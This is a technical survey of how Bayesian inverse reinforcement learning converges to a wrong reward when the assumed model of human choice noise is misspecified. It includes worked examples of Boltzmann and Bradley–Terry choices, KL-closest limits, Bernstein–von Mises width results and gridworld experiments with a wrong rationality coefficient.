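# Reward inference with a wrong model of human noise: how Bayesian posteriors become confident in the wrong reward

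## Inferring a reward from noisy human choices

In inverse reinforcement learning, a machine observes a person's behaviour and infers what the person wants. It does this by estimating a reward function that would account for the behaviour. A reward function assigns scores to outcomes. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer writes this function and the machine searches for behaviour with a high score. The inverse method appeals to researchers because many reward functions are hard to write down. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) gives driving as an example. A good driver balances several aims at once, and few drivers could say how much weight they give each one.

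People slip and misjudge, so the machine also needs a noise model, which gives an assumed probability for each choice a person might make, given the reward. Bayes' rule then turns the observed choices into a probability distribution over reward functions, called the reward posterior. The posterior narrows as choices accumulate, but whether it narrows around the right reward depends on the noise model.

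### Rewards, demonstrations and comparisons

Abbeel and Ng took the reward to be a linear combination of known features, and much later work does the same:

R(x) = θ₁φ₁(x) + θ₂φ₂(x) + …

Here x is an option, such as a route. Each φ measures one feature of the option, and each weight in θ sets how much that feature counts. The features are given, and the machine has to infer the weights.

Suppose a robot must cross a room with a rug in it, a setting that *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) uses for its illustrations. The features are steps taken and rug tiles crossed. Path A goes round the rug in 6 steps. Path B takes 4 steps and crosses 2 tiles. An owner with weights of −0.5 per step and −1 per tile gives A a reward of −3 and B a reward of −4, and so prefers A.

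The owner might convey this through a demonstration, by steering the robot along the preferred route, or through a pairwise comparison, by picking one of two paths. Jeon and colleagues treat either act as a choice from a set. In a comparison the set is the two paths shown, while in a demonstration it is every path the owner could have taken. Nobody observes that larger set directly, so the robot may get it wrong. A single demonstration also has many possible explanations. Brown, Cui and Niekum (2019), in *Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe a person who places a vase in the middle of a table. The person may want the vase in the centre, or may accept it anywhere on the table.

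### The Boltzmann and Bradley–Terry models

The usual noise model makes a person Boltzmann-rational: the probability of choosing an option grows exponentially with its reward.

P(x | θ) = exp(β·R(x)) / Σ exp(β·R(y)), with the sum running over every option y on offer

The rationality coefficient β sets the noise level. As Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, explain, β = 0 describes a person who picks at random, and as β grows without limit all the probability moves to the best option. With two options the formula reduces to the Bradley–Terry model, a logistic function of the reward difference:

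P(A over B | θ) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β·(R(A) − R(B))))

For the owner above, the difference is 1. At β = 1 the owner picks the detour 73% of the time, and at β = 3 the owner picks it 95% of the time. Mistakes are common when two options are close in value and rare when they are far apart, which is a large part of the model's appeal.

*The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) traces the formula to Zermelo's 1928 work on chess. Bradley and Terry rediscovered it in 1952, and developers of large language models now use it too. Under this model, odds multiply. If someone picks A over B at odds of 3 to 1, and B over C at 3 to 1, the model requires the odds of A over C to be 9 to 1, but real people's choices need not follow this rule.

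The formula also doesn't specify the value of β. Ghosal and colleagues report that earlier work often left the coefficient out, which amounts to setting it to 1, or picked a fixed value by rule of thumb. The practice continues in *Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Data-Parallel Gibbs Sampling* (Katupilla and Lakshminath, 2026), which fixes β at 5.

### From one choice to a posterior

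The Bayesian treatment dates from 2007, when Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, argued that behaviour usually carries too little information to single out one reward. They proposed computing a whole distribution:

P(θ | choices) ∝ P(θ) × P(choice 1 | θ) × P(choice 2 | θ) × …

The prior P(θ) describes how plausible the machine considers each reward before it sees any behaviour. The remaining factors form the likelihood, and each comes from the noise model. They can be multiplied if the choices are independent given the reward. Ramachandran and Amir justify this independence by assuming that the person's way of acting does not change over time. For tasks with many steps, they replace R(x) with the total reward the person could still collect after a given action by acting optimally from then on. They write α instead of β.

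One update takes a few lines. Suppose the robot considers two candidate owners. The careful owner has the weights above, −0.5 per step and −1 per rug tile. The indifferent owner also pays 0.5 per step but does not mind the rug, so for that owner A is worth −3 and B is worth −2. The prior gives each candidate 50%, and β is 1. The real owner picks A. A careful owner would do that with probability 0.73, an indifferent one with probability 0.27. Multiplying by the prior and rescaling so that the two numbers sum to 1 gives:

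P(careful | A) = (0.5 × 0.73) / (0.5 × 0.73 + 0.5 × 0.27) = 0.73

Each further choice of A multiplies the odds in favour of "careful" by e, about 2.7, so three choices of A bring the probability to 95%. With an assumed β of 3, a single choice of A brings the probability to 95%. Tripling the assumed β therefore gives one observation the weight of three, even though the owner's behaviour is the same.

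Full updates are often intractable over large families of rewards, and Jeon and colleagues note that much work computes only the maximum-likelihood estimate, the single reward under which the observed choices are most probable. In the example, that estimate is "careful" after one choice, and it omits the 27% probability that "careful" is wrong. If the reward difference can take any value and the owner picks A in 7 of 10 comparisons, the maximum-likelihood estimate of the difference at β = 1 is ln(7/3), or about 0.85. The estimate is the same if the owner picks A in 700 of 1,000 comparisons, but the posterior is narrower. Under a flat prior, its standard deviation is roughly 0.7 for the small sample and 0.07 for the large one.

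Ramachandran and Amir proved that a machine uncertain about the reward minimises its expected loss by acting optimally for the posterior's mean reward. That expected loss is averaged over the posterior, so the guarantee is only as reliable as the posterior. Neither simulated agent in their experiments was Boltzmann-rational. One had learned by trial and error and stopped short of the optimum, and the other looked only a limited number of steps ahead. The Bayesian method still recovered rewards more accurately than the earlier algorithm it was compared with. Beating a weaker method is a modest test, but it shows that a wrong noise model need not be ruinous.

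### What choices leave open under a correct model

Some features of a reward cannot be inferred from choices, even with the right noise model and unlimited data. Adding 100 to the reward of every option changes no choice probability, because the probabilities depend only on differences in reward. In tasks that unfold over time, a wider range of changes to the reward goes undetected. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) lists the constant shift as a special case of potential shaping, which adds a term that depends on where each step starts and ends. Potential shaping does not change the ranking of policies (rules for acting).

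Choices may also fail to identify the scale of the reward. The reward enters the formula only through the product β·R, so an owner with β = 2 behaves exactly like one with β = 1 and weights twice as large. If β is unknown, choices reveal only the ratios between weights, not their absolute size. If β is known, they reveal the size too, so a noisy chooser can be more informative than a perfect one, as Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) point out in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*. If someone picks A over B 73% of the time, the machine can infer how much they prefer A, whereas someone who never errs would show only that they prefer it. Skalse and colleagues warn that this depends heavily on the precise structure of the noise. The machine needs the noise model to convert an error rate into a strength of preference.

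These gaps are mostly harmless, since rewards that differ only by a shift or a positive scale factor have the same optimal behaviour. A wrong noise model is a different problem because it can make the posterior confident in the wrong reward.

### Measuring the distance between model and person

To say how wrong a noise model is, statisticians compare the real choice probabilities with the modelled ones by their KL divergence, the average log-ratio between the two, taken under the real probabilities. For two options, where the person picks A with probability p and the model predicts q:

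KL = p·ln(p/q) + (1 − p)·ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))

If a person picks A 80% of the time and the model predicts 60%, the KL divergence is 0.8·ln(0.8/0.6) + 0.2·ln(0.2/0.4) = 0.230 − 0.139 = 0.092. It would be zero only if the model also predicted 80%. Under Bayes' rule, each choice favours the true probabilities over the modelled ones by an average of 0.092 in log-likelihood, which compounds to a factor of about 9,400 over 100 choices. Errors of the same size in percentage points can give very different divergences. A model that predicts A with certainty is also off by 20 points, but its divergence is infinite because it gives zero probability to a choice the person makes 20% of the time.

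### Misspecification

Steinhardt's *Latent Variables and Model Mis-Specification* gives the statistical definition, in which a model is misspecified if no setting of its parameters matches the true distribution. Skalse and Abate use a broader definition for reward learning, in which a learner is misspecified whenever the link it assumes between reward and behaviour differs from the real one, even if some reward fits the behaviour perfectly. The broader definition is the useful one here because a wrong reward can fit perfectly. A noise model therefore counts as misspecified if no reward reproduces the person's real choice probabilities, or if only a wrong reward does.

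The machine can assume the wrong noise level. Suppose the owner chooses with β = 1 but the machine assumes β = 3. The owner picks A 73% of the time, and the machine infers a reward difference of 1/3 instead of 1. If every question has the same noise, all the inferred weights shrink by the same factor and the ranking of options stays the same. The ranking can change if the owner answers some questions more carefully than others, because the inferred reward differences are then off by different factors.

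The error can also lie in the form of the noise. Suppose someone picks A over B 75% of the time, B over C 75% of the time, and A over C 80% of the time. The first two rates imply 90% for the last pair under the Bradley–Terry model, so no choice of rewards or β fits all three. Some departures from this model are slight. The Thurstone–Mosteller model, which uses a curve derived from the normal distribution instead of the logistic curve, implies 91% for the last pair, and Hamilton and colleagues note that the two models usually give very similar fits. Human biases can cause much larger departures. Skalse and Abate doubt that anyone will ever build a model of human behaviour wholly free of misspecification, except perhaps in narrow domains.

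### An early warning

*Model Mis-specification and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Steinhardt and Evans, 2017) discusses what mis-specification could mean for machines that learn human values. It starts from the fact that nobody observes a reward function. Models are trained to predict actions instead, and a model can do this well even if it has inferred the wrong reward.

One of Steinhardt and Evans's examples is a person who does a boring task for 99 days to reach an important goal on day 100. A model on which the person enjoys boring tasks predicts 99% of the days correctly. Bayes' rule weighs likelihoods rather than hit rates, but this model can still beat one that understands the goal. If it assigns 99% probability to another boring day each time, its log-likelihood over the 100 days is −5.6. A model with the right goal but a few wrong details, which assigns 94% probability to the actual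 action each day, scores −6.2. Steinhardt and Evans also point to a precedent in language modelling, where models that treated sentences as sequences of words predicted better than models built on grammatical trees.

In a small simulation, Alice has nine days to finish a tedious task and puts it off until the last. The first model treats her as optimal apart from Boltzmann noise of unknown level. After six days of delay, it assigns very high probability to finishing mattering less to her than the effort of the work. When she finally does the task, the estimate jumps back to about its prior value, because only a high noise level can explain the whole sequence. A second model, which allows for hyperbolic discounting (a tendency to give too much weight to the immediate present), never assigns high probability to her not caring about the task. The first model was free to learn the noise level,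 so its error came from the form of its noise model, and a better β would not have fixed it.

Steinhardt's remedy was to judge a model by its predictions across many situations instead of one. His essay with Evans describes a case where this may not work. Bob smokes, and would keep smoking even if a fully effective treatment became available, perhaps because he is in denial about the risks. The theory that Bob values smoking may be false even though it predicts his behaviour in many circumstances.

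These examples are constructed, so they cannot show how often such failures occur or how large they are. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, a later theoretical analysis from 2024, gives the concern more weight. It finds that very mild misspecification can produce very large errors in the inferred reward. Steinhardt stresses that misspecification can persist with plenty of data, which makes it a separate problem from overfitting, where a model mistakes chance patterns in a small sample for real ones. Collecting more observations, the usual response to a doubtful estimate, helps with overfitting but may not correct a reward inferred with the wrong noise model.

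## What a Bayesian posterior converges to when the likelihood is wrong

As choices accumulate, a posterior built on a wrong noise model still converges to the KL-closest reward, the one whose predicted choice probabilities have the smallest KL divergence from the person's real ones. The person's actual reward affects this limit only through the choices it leads to.

### Posterior odds between two rewards

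Take two candidate rewards, θ and θ′. After n independent choices x₁, …, xₙ, Bayes' rule gives:

ln(posterior odds of θ over θ′) = ln(prior odds) + Σ ln(P(xᵢ | θ) / P(xᵢ | θ′))

Each choice adds one log-likelihood ratio to the sum. Write p(x) for the real probability that the person chooses x. By the law of large numbers, the average of these ratios approaches its expected value under p. Multiplying and dividing by p(x) inside the logarithm splits that expected value into two KL divergences:

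E[ln(P(x | θ) / P(x | θ′))] = E[ln(p(x) / P(x | θ′))] − E[ln(p(x) / P(x | θ))] = KL(θ′) − KL(θ)

Here KL(θ) is short for the divergence from the real choice distribution to the one the noise model predicts under θ. If the person answers several kinds of question, it is an average over them, weighted by how often each kind comes up. The prior odds do not change with n, so for large n:

posterior odds ≈ prior odds × exp(n × (KL(θ′) − KL(θ)))

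As the number of observations n increases, the odds grow exponentially in favour of whichever reward has the smaller divergence. Random fluctuations in the log-odds grow like √n, but the systematic part grows like n and eventually becomes much larger.

If the noise model is correct, the person's reward has a divergence of zero, so no other reward can fit better. A wrong noise model usually makes that divergence positive, and any reward that fits better will then end up with a higher posterior probability.

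### The two-question example

Suppose a reward has two features and the person's true weights are (1, 2), so a unit of feature 2 is worth twice as much as a unit of feature 1. The learner asks two kinds of question. The options in a feature-1 question differ only by one unit of feature 1, and the options in a feature-2 question differ only by one unit of feature 2.

The person finds feature 1 easy to judge and answers questions about it with β = 3. Feature 2 is harder to judge, as a small health risk is harder to judge than a price, so the person answers questions about it with β = 0.5. The learner assumes β = 1 for every question.

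| | Feature-1 questions | Feature-2 questions |
|---|---|---|
| True reward difference | 1 | 2 |
| Person's β | 3 | 0.5 |
| β × difference | 3 | 1 |
| Person picks the better option | 95.3% | 73.1% |
| Difference inferred at β = 1 | 3 | 1 |

A learner who assumes β = 1 treats the product of β and the reward difference as the reward difference itself, so the posterior converges to weights of (3, 1). These weights reproduce both choice rates exactly, so their KL divergence is zero. But they reverse the ranking of the features, so the learner would choose a unit of feature 1 over a unit of feature 2 on behalf of a person who prefers feature 2.

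Under the learner's noise model, the true weights (1, 2) predict rates of 73.1% on feature-1 questions and 88.1% on feature-2 questions. The KL divergences of these predictions from the actual rates are 0.170 and 0.083, an average of 0.126. After 100 questions of each kind, the odds favouring (3, 1) over the true weights have typically grown by a factor of e^25, or about 90 billion. A prior that favoured the true weights by a million to one would delay this result by only about 110 questions.

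No statistical test on these answers could expose the mistake, because a person with weights (3, 1) and β = 1 would give each answer with the same probability as the actual person. The learner would need other evidence, such as answers to a different kind of question or knowledge of how reliably the person judges each feature.

### From two rewards to a whole space of them

A learner usually considers a continuum of rewards, where no single reward has positive probability, so the argument has to compare regions instead. Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, proved that under certain conditions the posterior ends up confined to a set he called the asymptotic carrier. This set contains the KL-closest parameters among those the prior allows, and it may have more than one point.

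In a later paper, *Consistency a Posteriori* (1970), Berk gave conditions under which the posterior converges to a single point, again without assuming that the model is right. He found that this convergence holds under mild conditions for exponential models, a family that includes the Boltzmann model with linear rewards and a known β.

A learner that computes only a maximum-likelihood estimate converges to the same limit. White showed in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Misspecified Models* (1982) that the estimate converges to a well-defined value even when the model is wrong, though that value may not be the quantity the analyst wants. The two-question learner therefore still ends up at (3, 1) if it computes a point estimate instead of a full posterior.

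In larger models, the posterior may not concentrate at the KL-closest point even if the prior puts some probability near it. *On Posterior Concentration in Misspecified Models* (Ramamoorthi, Sriram and Martin, 2013) gives examples in which further assumptions are necessary. *Bernstein–von Mises theorem and misspecified models*, a review by Bochkina (2022), describes simulations in which the posterior concentrated on a mixture of models that came closer to the data than any one of them, instead of on the best single model. A reward with a fixed, small number of weights and a single KL minimum, as in the two-question example, avoids these complications.

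### When several rewards tie

Some rewards tie because they make identical predictions. Suppose the learner asks only trade-off questions, which offer a unit of feature 1 against a unit of feature 2. The answers depend only on the difference between the two weights, so (1, 2), (5, 6) and (−3, −2) all fit equally well. The likelihood ratio between any two of them is exactly 1, so their posterior odds stay at the prior odds however many questions the person answers.

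It is harder to predict where the posterior concentrates when the fit worsens faster around some of the tied parameters than around others. *Singular Equilibrium and Selection of Narratives* (Jin, 2026) studies a worker whose career has gone badly and who considers two parameters, her ability and her circumstances. Zero ability explains her career under any circumstances, and one particular positive level of ability explains it equally well under one particular value of circumstances. Jin proves that the posterior concentrates on the explanation with the smaller local learning coefficient, a number that reflects how much of the nearby parameter space fits almost as well.

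Zero ability has a coefficient of 1/2, because only one parameter has to be near a special value, while the alternative has a coefficient of 1. The odds in favour of zero ability therefore grow roughly like √n. This is far slower than the exponential growth in the odds between rewards that fit unequally well, but the worker still ends up blaming herself even though the evidence fits both explanations. Layered neural networks also have ties of this kind, so a reward learned by such a network could depend partly on how its designers parametrised the network.

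Two rewards can also tie when they make different predictions that are equally wrong. In the robot-and-rug example with β = 1, the careful owner takes the detour with probability 0.73 and the indifferent owner with probability 0.27. If the real owner takes it half the time, the log-odds of "careful" follow a random walk, rising by 1 with each detour and falling by 1 with each short cut. After 1,000 choices, the posterior gives one candidate more than 99% in about 87% of datasets, and chance determines which one.

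Yang and Zhu (2018), in *The good, the bad, and the ugly*, analysed this behaviour to explain why Bayesian studies of evolutionary trees so often report near-certainty. In their simplest case, the data are tosses of a fair coin, and one candidate model gives heads a probability of 0.4 and the other 0.6. After 1,000 tosses, each model's posterior probability lies between 1% and 99% in only 27% of datasets. This falls to 0.9% of datasets after a million tosses.

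Even when the tie is slightly broken, the posterior can still strongly favor the worse model. When Yang and Zhu changed 0.4 to 0.42, which is less wrong than 0.6, the worse model still got more than 99% of the posterior in 14.8% of datasets of 1,000 tosses. The chance of this stayed above 1% until about 11,600 tosses. The exponential formula for the odds describes the posterior's eventual behavior, which may take a long time to appear when the KL gap is small.

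The danger is greatest when the learner considers only a few candidate rewards. If the robot could assign any reward difference to the two paths, it would converge to a difference of zero, which correctly predicts that the owner chooses each path 50% of the time.

### The shape and width of the posterior

The Bernstein–von Mises theorem describes the posterior when data are plentiful. If the model is correct, the posterior is approximately normal, and its 95% intervals contain the true value in about 95% of repeated datasets. *The Bernstein-Von-Mises theorem under misspecification* (Kleijn and van der Vaart, 2012) extends the theorem to wrong models.

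The result uses two matrices, both computed from the log-likelihood of a single observation, evaluated at the KL-closest parameter θ*, and averaged over the real distribution of the data.

- H is minus the expected second derivative. It measures how sharply the fit deteriorates as θ moves away from θ*.
- J is the expected outer product of the first derivative with itself. It measures how much the slope of the log-likelihood varies from one observation to the next.

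For independent observations from one distribution, Kleijn and van der Vaart assume the following:

- θ* is the unique KL minimum and lies in the interior of the parameter space.
- The log-likelihood is smooth near θ*, with limits on how fast it can change, and H and J are invertible.
- The prior density is continuous and positive around θ*.
- Statistical tests can separate θ* from parameters at any fixed distance. A compact parameter space and a suitably continuous model are enough for this.

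Then the posterior approaches a normal distribution centred on the maximum-likelihood estimate, with covariance H⁻¹/n. The convergence is in total variation, meaning that the largest difference between the two distributions' probabilities for any region goes to zero. The maximum-likelihood estimate itself varies from dataset to dataset. Its distribution is approximately normal around θ*, with covariance H⁻¹JH⁻¹/n, known as the sandwich covariance.

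If the model is correct, J equals H and the sandwich covariance reduces to H⁻¹, so the posterior has the right width. If the model is wrong, the two covariances generally differ. A wrong likelihood can therefore give the posterior the wrong centre, because θ* is not the person's reward, and separately the wrong width, because H⁻¹ is not the sandwich covariance.

An example from Kleijn and van der Vaart has only the second problem. In the model, the data are normal with an unknown mean and a standard deviation of 1, but the real standard deviation is different. The KL-closest mean is still the true mean. But if the real standard deviation is 2, the posterior is half as wide as it should be, and a 95% interval covers the true mean only 67% of the time. If the real standard deviation is 0.5, the interval is twice as wide as necessary and covers the mean 99.99% of the time.

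The two-question example has only the first problem. Its answers aren't identically distributed, because the learner asks a fixed number of questions of each kind. Koers, Szabó and van der Vaart (2023), in *Misspecified Bernstein-Von Mises theorem for hierarchical models*, prove a version of the theorem that allows for this. For a question about one unit of one feature, the contribution to H is q(1 − q), where q is the predicted choice rate. After 1,000 questions of each kind, the posterior variances are:

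feature 1: 1 / (1,000 × 0.953 × 0.047) ≈ 0.022, a standard deviation of 0.15

feature 2: 1 / (1,000 × 0.731 × 0.269) ≈ 0.0051, a standard deviation of 0.07

No question involves both features, so the errors in the two weights are independent. The standard deviation of the gap between the weights is √(0.022 + 0.0051) ≈ 0.165. The posterior puts the gap at 3 − 1 = 2 in favour of feature 1, about 12 standard deviations from zero, although the true gap is 1 in favour of feature 2.

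Because the predicted rates equal the real ones, J equals H and the posterior has exactly the right width. Its 95% intervals are roughly 2.7 to 3.3 and 0.86 to 1.14. Across repeated datasets, such intervals contain the KL-closest weights 95% of the time and the person's weights almost never. With 100,000 questions of each kind, the false gap would be about 120 standard deviations from zero. The influence of a prior, by contrast, fades as data accumulate (Jewson, 2026, *Bayesian inference under model misspecification*).

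Much of the statistical literature is about the posterior's width. As Bochkina notes, analysts usually assume that θ* is the quantity of interest, in some applications with good reason. Koers and colleagues replace a complicated physical model with a normal distribution that has the same mean and covariance, and prove that the KL-closest parameter is still the true one. A learner that infers rewards has no such guarantee, because it is trying to learn what the person wants, and the theorem does not limit how far that can be from θ*.

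### Logistic choices and log-concave posteriors

The conditions of the general theorem are technical, and choice models have a structure that makes many of them unnecessary. With linear rewards and a fixed β, the logarithm of a Boltzmann choice probability is:

ln P(x | θ) = β·θ·φ(x) − ln Σ exp(β·θ·φ(y))

The first term is linear in θ, and the logarithm of the sum is convex, so the whole expression is concave. Summing over choices preserves concavity. If the prior is also log-concave, as a normal prior is, the posterior is too, so it has a single peak.

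*Bernstein-von Mises theorem for log-concave posteriors* (Brunel, 2026) proves the theorem for this setting without requiring the log-likelihood itself to be smooth. The main requirements are that the slope of the log-likelihood has finite variance at the limit and that the KL divergence curves upwards there in every direction. Choice models with bounded features meet the first requirement, and they also meet the second if the questions together give information about every weight.

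Brunel uses "misspecified" more narrowly than this field does. He assumes that the data come from some member of the model family, and calls the model misspecified if the prior excludes that member. By this definition the two-question example is well specified, because weights of (3, 1) with β = 1 generate exactly the observed behaviour. His theorem for limits in the interior of the parameter space therefore applies, and gives the normal posterior around (3, 1) computed above. Proving that a posterior takes this form is no evidence that it is centred on what the person wants.

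Brunel's misspecified case arises if the designer also bounds the rewards. Suppose the prior allows no weight above 2. It then excludes the point (3, 1), and the KL-closest allowed reward is (2, 1), on the boundary. Brunel shows that the posterior around such a limit is not normal in every direction. Along the boundary it has the usual width, which shrinks like 1/√n. Perpendicular to the boundary it decays exponentially from the edge, and its width shrinks like 1/n.

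In the example, the learner predicts that the person picks the better option in 88.1% of feature-1 questions, but the real rate is 95.3%. This difference of 7.2 percentage points pushes the estimated weight towards its upper limit of 2. After 1,000 questions, the posterior density falls off like exp(−72 × distance from the limit), so the weight is on average only 0.014 below the limit. A normal posterior with the same curvature would have a standard deviation of about 0.1. The limit keeps the estimate closer to the true value of 1, but it also concentrates the posterior more tightly around a wrong value.

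### Adding questions that trade one feature against the other

So far the learner has asked about each feature separately. Suppose it also asks the person to choose between the two features, as often as it asks each other kind of question, and the person answers these trade-off questions with β = 1, as the learner assumes. The person prefers feature 2 by a reward difference of 1, so they pick feature 1 only 26.9% of the time, whereas weights of (3, 1) predict that they pick it 88.1% of the time.

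No pair of weights now fits all three rates. The limit is the pair at which the slope of the average KL divergence is zero. With σ for the logistic function, that means:

(0.953 − σ(θ₁)) + (0.269 − σ(θ₁ − θ₂)) = 0

(0.731 − σ(θ₂)) − (0.269 − σ(θ₁ − θ₂)) = 0

The solution is about (1.49, 1.88), which puts feature 2 back on top.

| Question | Person's rate | Predicted at (3, 1) | Predicted at (1.49, 1.88) |
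|---|---|---|---|
| Feature-1: picks the better option | 95.3% | 95.3% | 81.6% |
| Feature-2: picks the better option | 73.1% | 73.1% | 86.7% |
| Trade-off: picks feature 1 | 26.9% | 88.1% | 40.5% |
| Average KL divergence | – | 0.336 | 0.063 |

The misfit is now easy to see. The two equations force the learner's predictions to be wrong by the same amount, 13.6 percentage points, on every kind of question. In 1,000 feature-1 questions, it expects the person to pick the better option about 816 times, give or take 12, but the person does so about 953 times. White's paper also gives formal tests for misspecification, based on the information matrix equality, which says that H and J are equal when the model is correct. With the original two kinds of question, there would have been no misfit for these tests to detect.

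The true weights (1, 2) have an average divergence of 0.084 on this mix of questions, which is still higher than that of (1.49, 1.88), so the posterior converges to (1.49, 1.88). Feature 2 is really worth twice as much as feature 1, but the learner puts the ratio at 1.26. It correctly ranks one unit of feature 2 above one unit of feature 1, but it can get other decisions wrong. Offered 1.5 units of feature 1 or one unit of feature 2, it would choose feature 1, while the person would choose feature 2.

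This version of the example also has the wrong width. For one question of each kind, the matrices are:

H = [0.391, −0.241; −0.241, 0.356]

J = [0.242, −0.197; −0.197, 0.393]

The semicolon separates the rows. H depends on the variance of the answers that the learner expects, q(1 − q), and J on the variance they really have, p(1 − p). After 1,000 questions of each kind, the two covariances are:

posterior, H⁻¹/1,000 = [0.0044, 0.0030; 0.0030, 0.0048]

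sandwich, H⁻¹JH⁻¹/1,000 = [0.0030, 0.0029; 0.0029, 0.0056]

| | Posterior standard deviation | Actual standard deviation of the estimate | Coverage of a 95% interval for the KL-closest value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight of feature 1 | 0.066 | 0.055 | 98% |
| Weight of feature 2 | 0.069 | 0.075 | 93% |

On the same dataset, the posterior is too wide for one weight and too narrow for the other. These figures assume a fixed number of questions of each kind. If the kind of each question were chosen at random, the estimates would vary a little more, with standard deviations of 0.060 and 0.079.

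Both width errors are small compared with the error in the centre. The true weight of feature 1 lies more than 7 posterior standard deviations from the estimate. *Variational bagging* (Fan, Ohn and colleagues, 2025) describes a width correction that averages the posteriors from many resampled copies of the dataset. If each copy is as large as the original, the averaged posterior has a covariance of H⁻¹ plus the sandwich covariance. For feature 1, this would raise the standard deviation from 0.066 to 0.086, leaving the true weight almost 6 standard deviations away. Tempering the posterior with a single power w cannot match both widths here, since one has to shrink and the other has to grow.

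The mix of questions matters far more than the width. With 1,000 questions of each original kind, the learner needs about 480 trade-off questions before the limit ranks feature 2 above feature 1. With fewer, the ranking stays reversed no matter how many more questions the learner asks in the same proportions. If trade-off questions vastly outnumber the rest, the limit approaches (1.26, 2.26), which has the right gap between the weights but the wrong ratio.

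A robot that chooses its own questions therefore has some control over what it comes to believe. *Asymptotic Behavior of Bayesian Learners with Misspecified Models* (2019) analyses learners whose actions affect the data they receive. Their beliefs concentrate on parameters that nearly minimize KL divergence for the mix of actions taken so far, so these parameters can change as the mix does. If the robot in the example asked mainly about single features because those answers seemed clearer, it would keep its posterior at a limit where feature 1 comes first.

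## Gridworld experiments with the wrong noise level

In experiments in small simulated worlds, a single wrong β caused large losses, mostly when the learner overestimated β. This happened even though being wrong about the noise by the same factor everywhere should not change how the learner ranks the features. In the two-question example, the ranking was wrong because the person's noise level differed between the two kinds of question. The losses in the simulated worlds depend on what else the learner assumes about the reward.

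### When a wrong β only rescales the reward

Because β and the weights θ enter the Boltzmann model only as a product, a learner that assumes a coefficient β̂, with plenty of data and no other restrictions, settles on weights θ̂ where

β̂·θ̂ = β·θ, so θ̂ = (β/β̂)·θ

The ratios between weights are right, and the optimal behaviour is too. The same holds for multi-step tasks in Ramachandran and Amir's model, because the value of an action grows in proportion to the reward.

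Skalse and Abate proved that under the Boltzmann model, the inferred reward ranks policies correctly however wrong the assumed β is. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* restates this using a distance between rewards that is zero only when they rank all policies the same way. The distance between the true and inferred rewards is zero for every pair of real and assumed β values. A later, longer paper, *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), lets β depend on the reward function as a whole. A person could be careful in tasks with high stakes and careless in others, and the inferred reward would still rank policies correctly, as long as β is the same for every choice within a task.

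### When the scale of the reward is fixed

The learner can compensate for a wrong β only if it can rescale the reward weights. Many experiments prevent this by considering only weight vectors of a fixed length, which makes the set of candidate rewards finite or at least manageable.

Suppose a person has weights (0.6, 0.8), a vector of length 1. The person answers equal numbers of questions about each feature, as in the two-question example, but with β = 1 throughout. They pick the better option 64.6% of the time for feature 1 and 69.0% for feature 2. A learner that considers only weights of length 1 converges to the following:

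| Assumed β | Inferred weights | Feature 2 relative to feature 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | (0.61, 0.79) | 1.30 |
| 1 (correct) | (0.60, 0.80) | 1.33 |
| 3 | (0.35, 0.94) | 2.69 |
| 10 | (0.07, 1.00) | 14.3 |

If the learner assumes a β of 10, it would need weights of (0.06, 0.08) to match the person's choice rates, but its weights must have length 1. Any weights of that length predict far fewer mistakes than the person makes. The best fit puts nearly all the weight on feature 2, where mistakes are rarer, and predicts near-random answers about feature 1. The learner then prefers one unit of feature 2 to ten units of feature 1, while the person prefers just two units of feature 1 to one unit of feature 2. Underestimating β by the same factor of ten barely changes the ratio of the weights.

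If the reward weights may have any length up to a maximum, a learner that overestimates β can still shrink them and keep the right ratios, but one that underestimates β needs longer weights, which may exceed the maximum.

An informative prior also fixes the scale, though less rigidly. In *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026) give the reward of every square in a gridworld a normal prior centred on −1. The data outweigh this prior where demonstrations are plentiful, but the estimate stays near −1 for squares the person never visits, whatever β the learner assumes. If a visited square is really worth −2 and the learner overestimates β threefold, the estimate for that square shrinks towards −0.67, which makes it look better than an unvisited one.

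### Noise levels that differ within one dataset

A single β also fails when the amount of noise varies between observations, and several methods now model this variation. In *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers* (2023), each teacher has their own β, which the learner knows in advance, and the learner chooses what to ask and which teacher to ask.

*Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) gives each feature its own coefficient β, because a person demonstrating a task attends to some features and overlooks others. The robot asks for further demonstrations that concentrate on the neglected features. It assumes a high β for those features in the new demonstrations and a low one for the rest, and fits a single set of reward weights to both batches. The robot can therefore attribute the person's earlier neglect of a feature to inattention, whereas a learner with one β for all features would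 conclude that the feature matters little.

Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, set β separately for each comparison used to train a language model. A second language model estimates the probability D that a cognitive bias produced the person's answer, and the coefficient falls as D rises:

β = 1 / (1 + exp(−k·(t − D)))

The threshold t sets where the coefficient drops, and k sets how steeply it drops. In the standard test, three out of four labels favoured the biased response. Models trained with the adjustment preferred biased responses significantly less often than models trained without it.

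This β acts more like a weight on each observation than a noise level, because it depends on which response the person chose. As a result, the probabilities of the two possible answers need not sum to 1. For example, with a reward difference of 1, and a β of 1 for the unbiased answer and 0.1 for the biased one, the probabilities are 0.73 and 0.48.

### Default, fitted and true coefficients

Ghosal and colleagues ran the most thorough test of a wrong β. Their simulated person moves through a 10-by-10 grid with a goal in the bottom-right corner. Each square has one of four colours. A reward function assigns a number to each colour, and the four numbers form a unit vector. Ghosal and colleagues limited the candidates to 1,000 such vectors so that the learner could compute the posterior exactly by evaluating each one.

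The person gives feedback in one of three forms:

- **Demonstrations:** the person steers through the grid from a given starting square.
- **Comparisons:** the person picks the better of two paths.
- **Stops:** the person watches the robot's planned path and chooses the moment at which to halt it.

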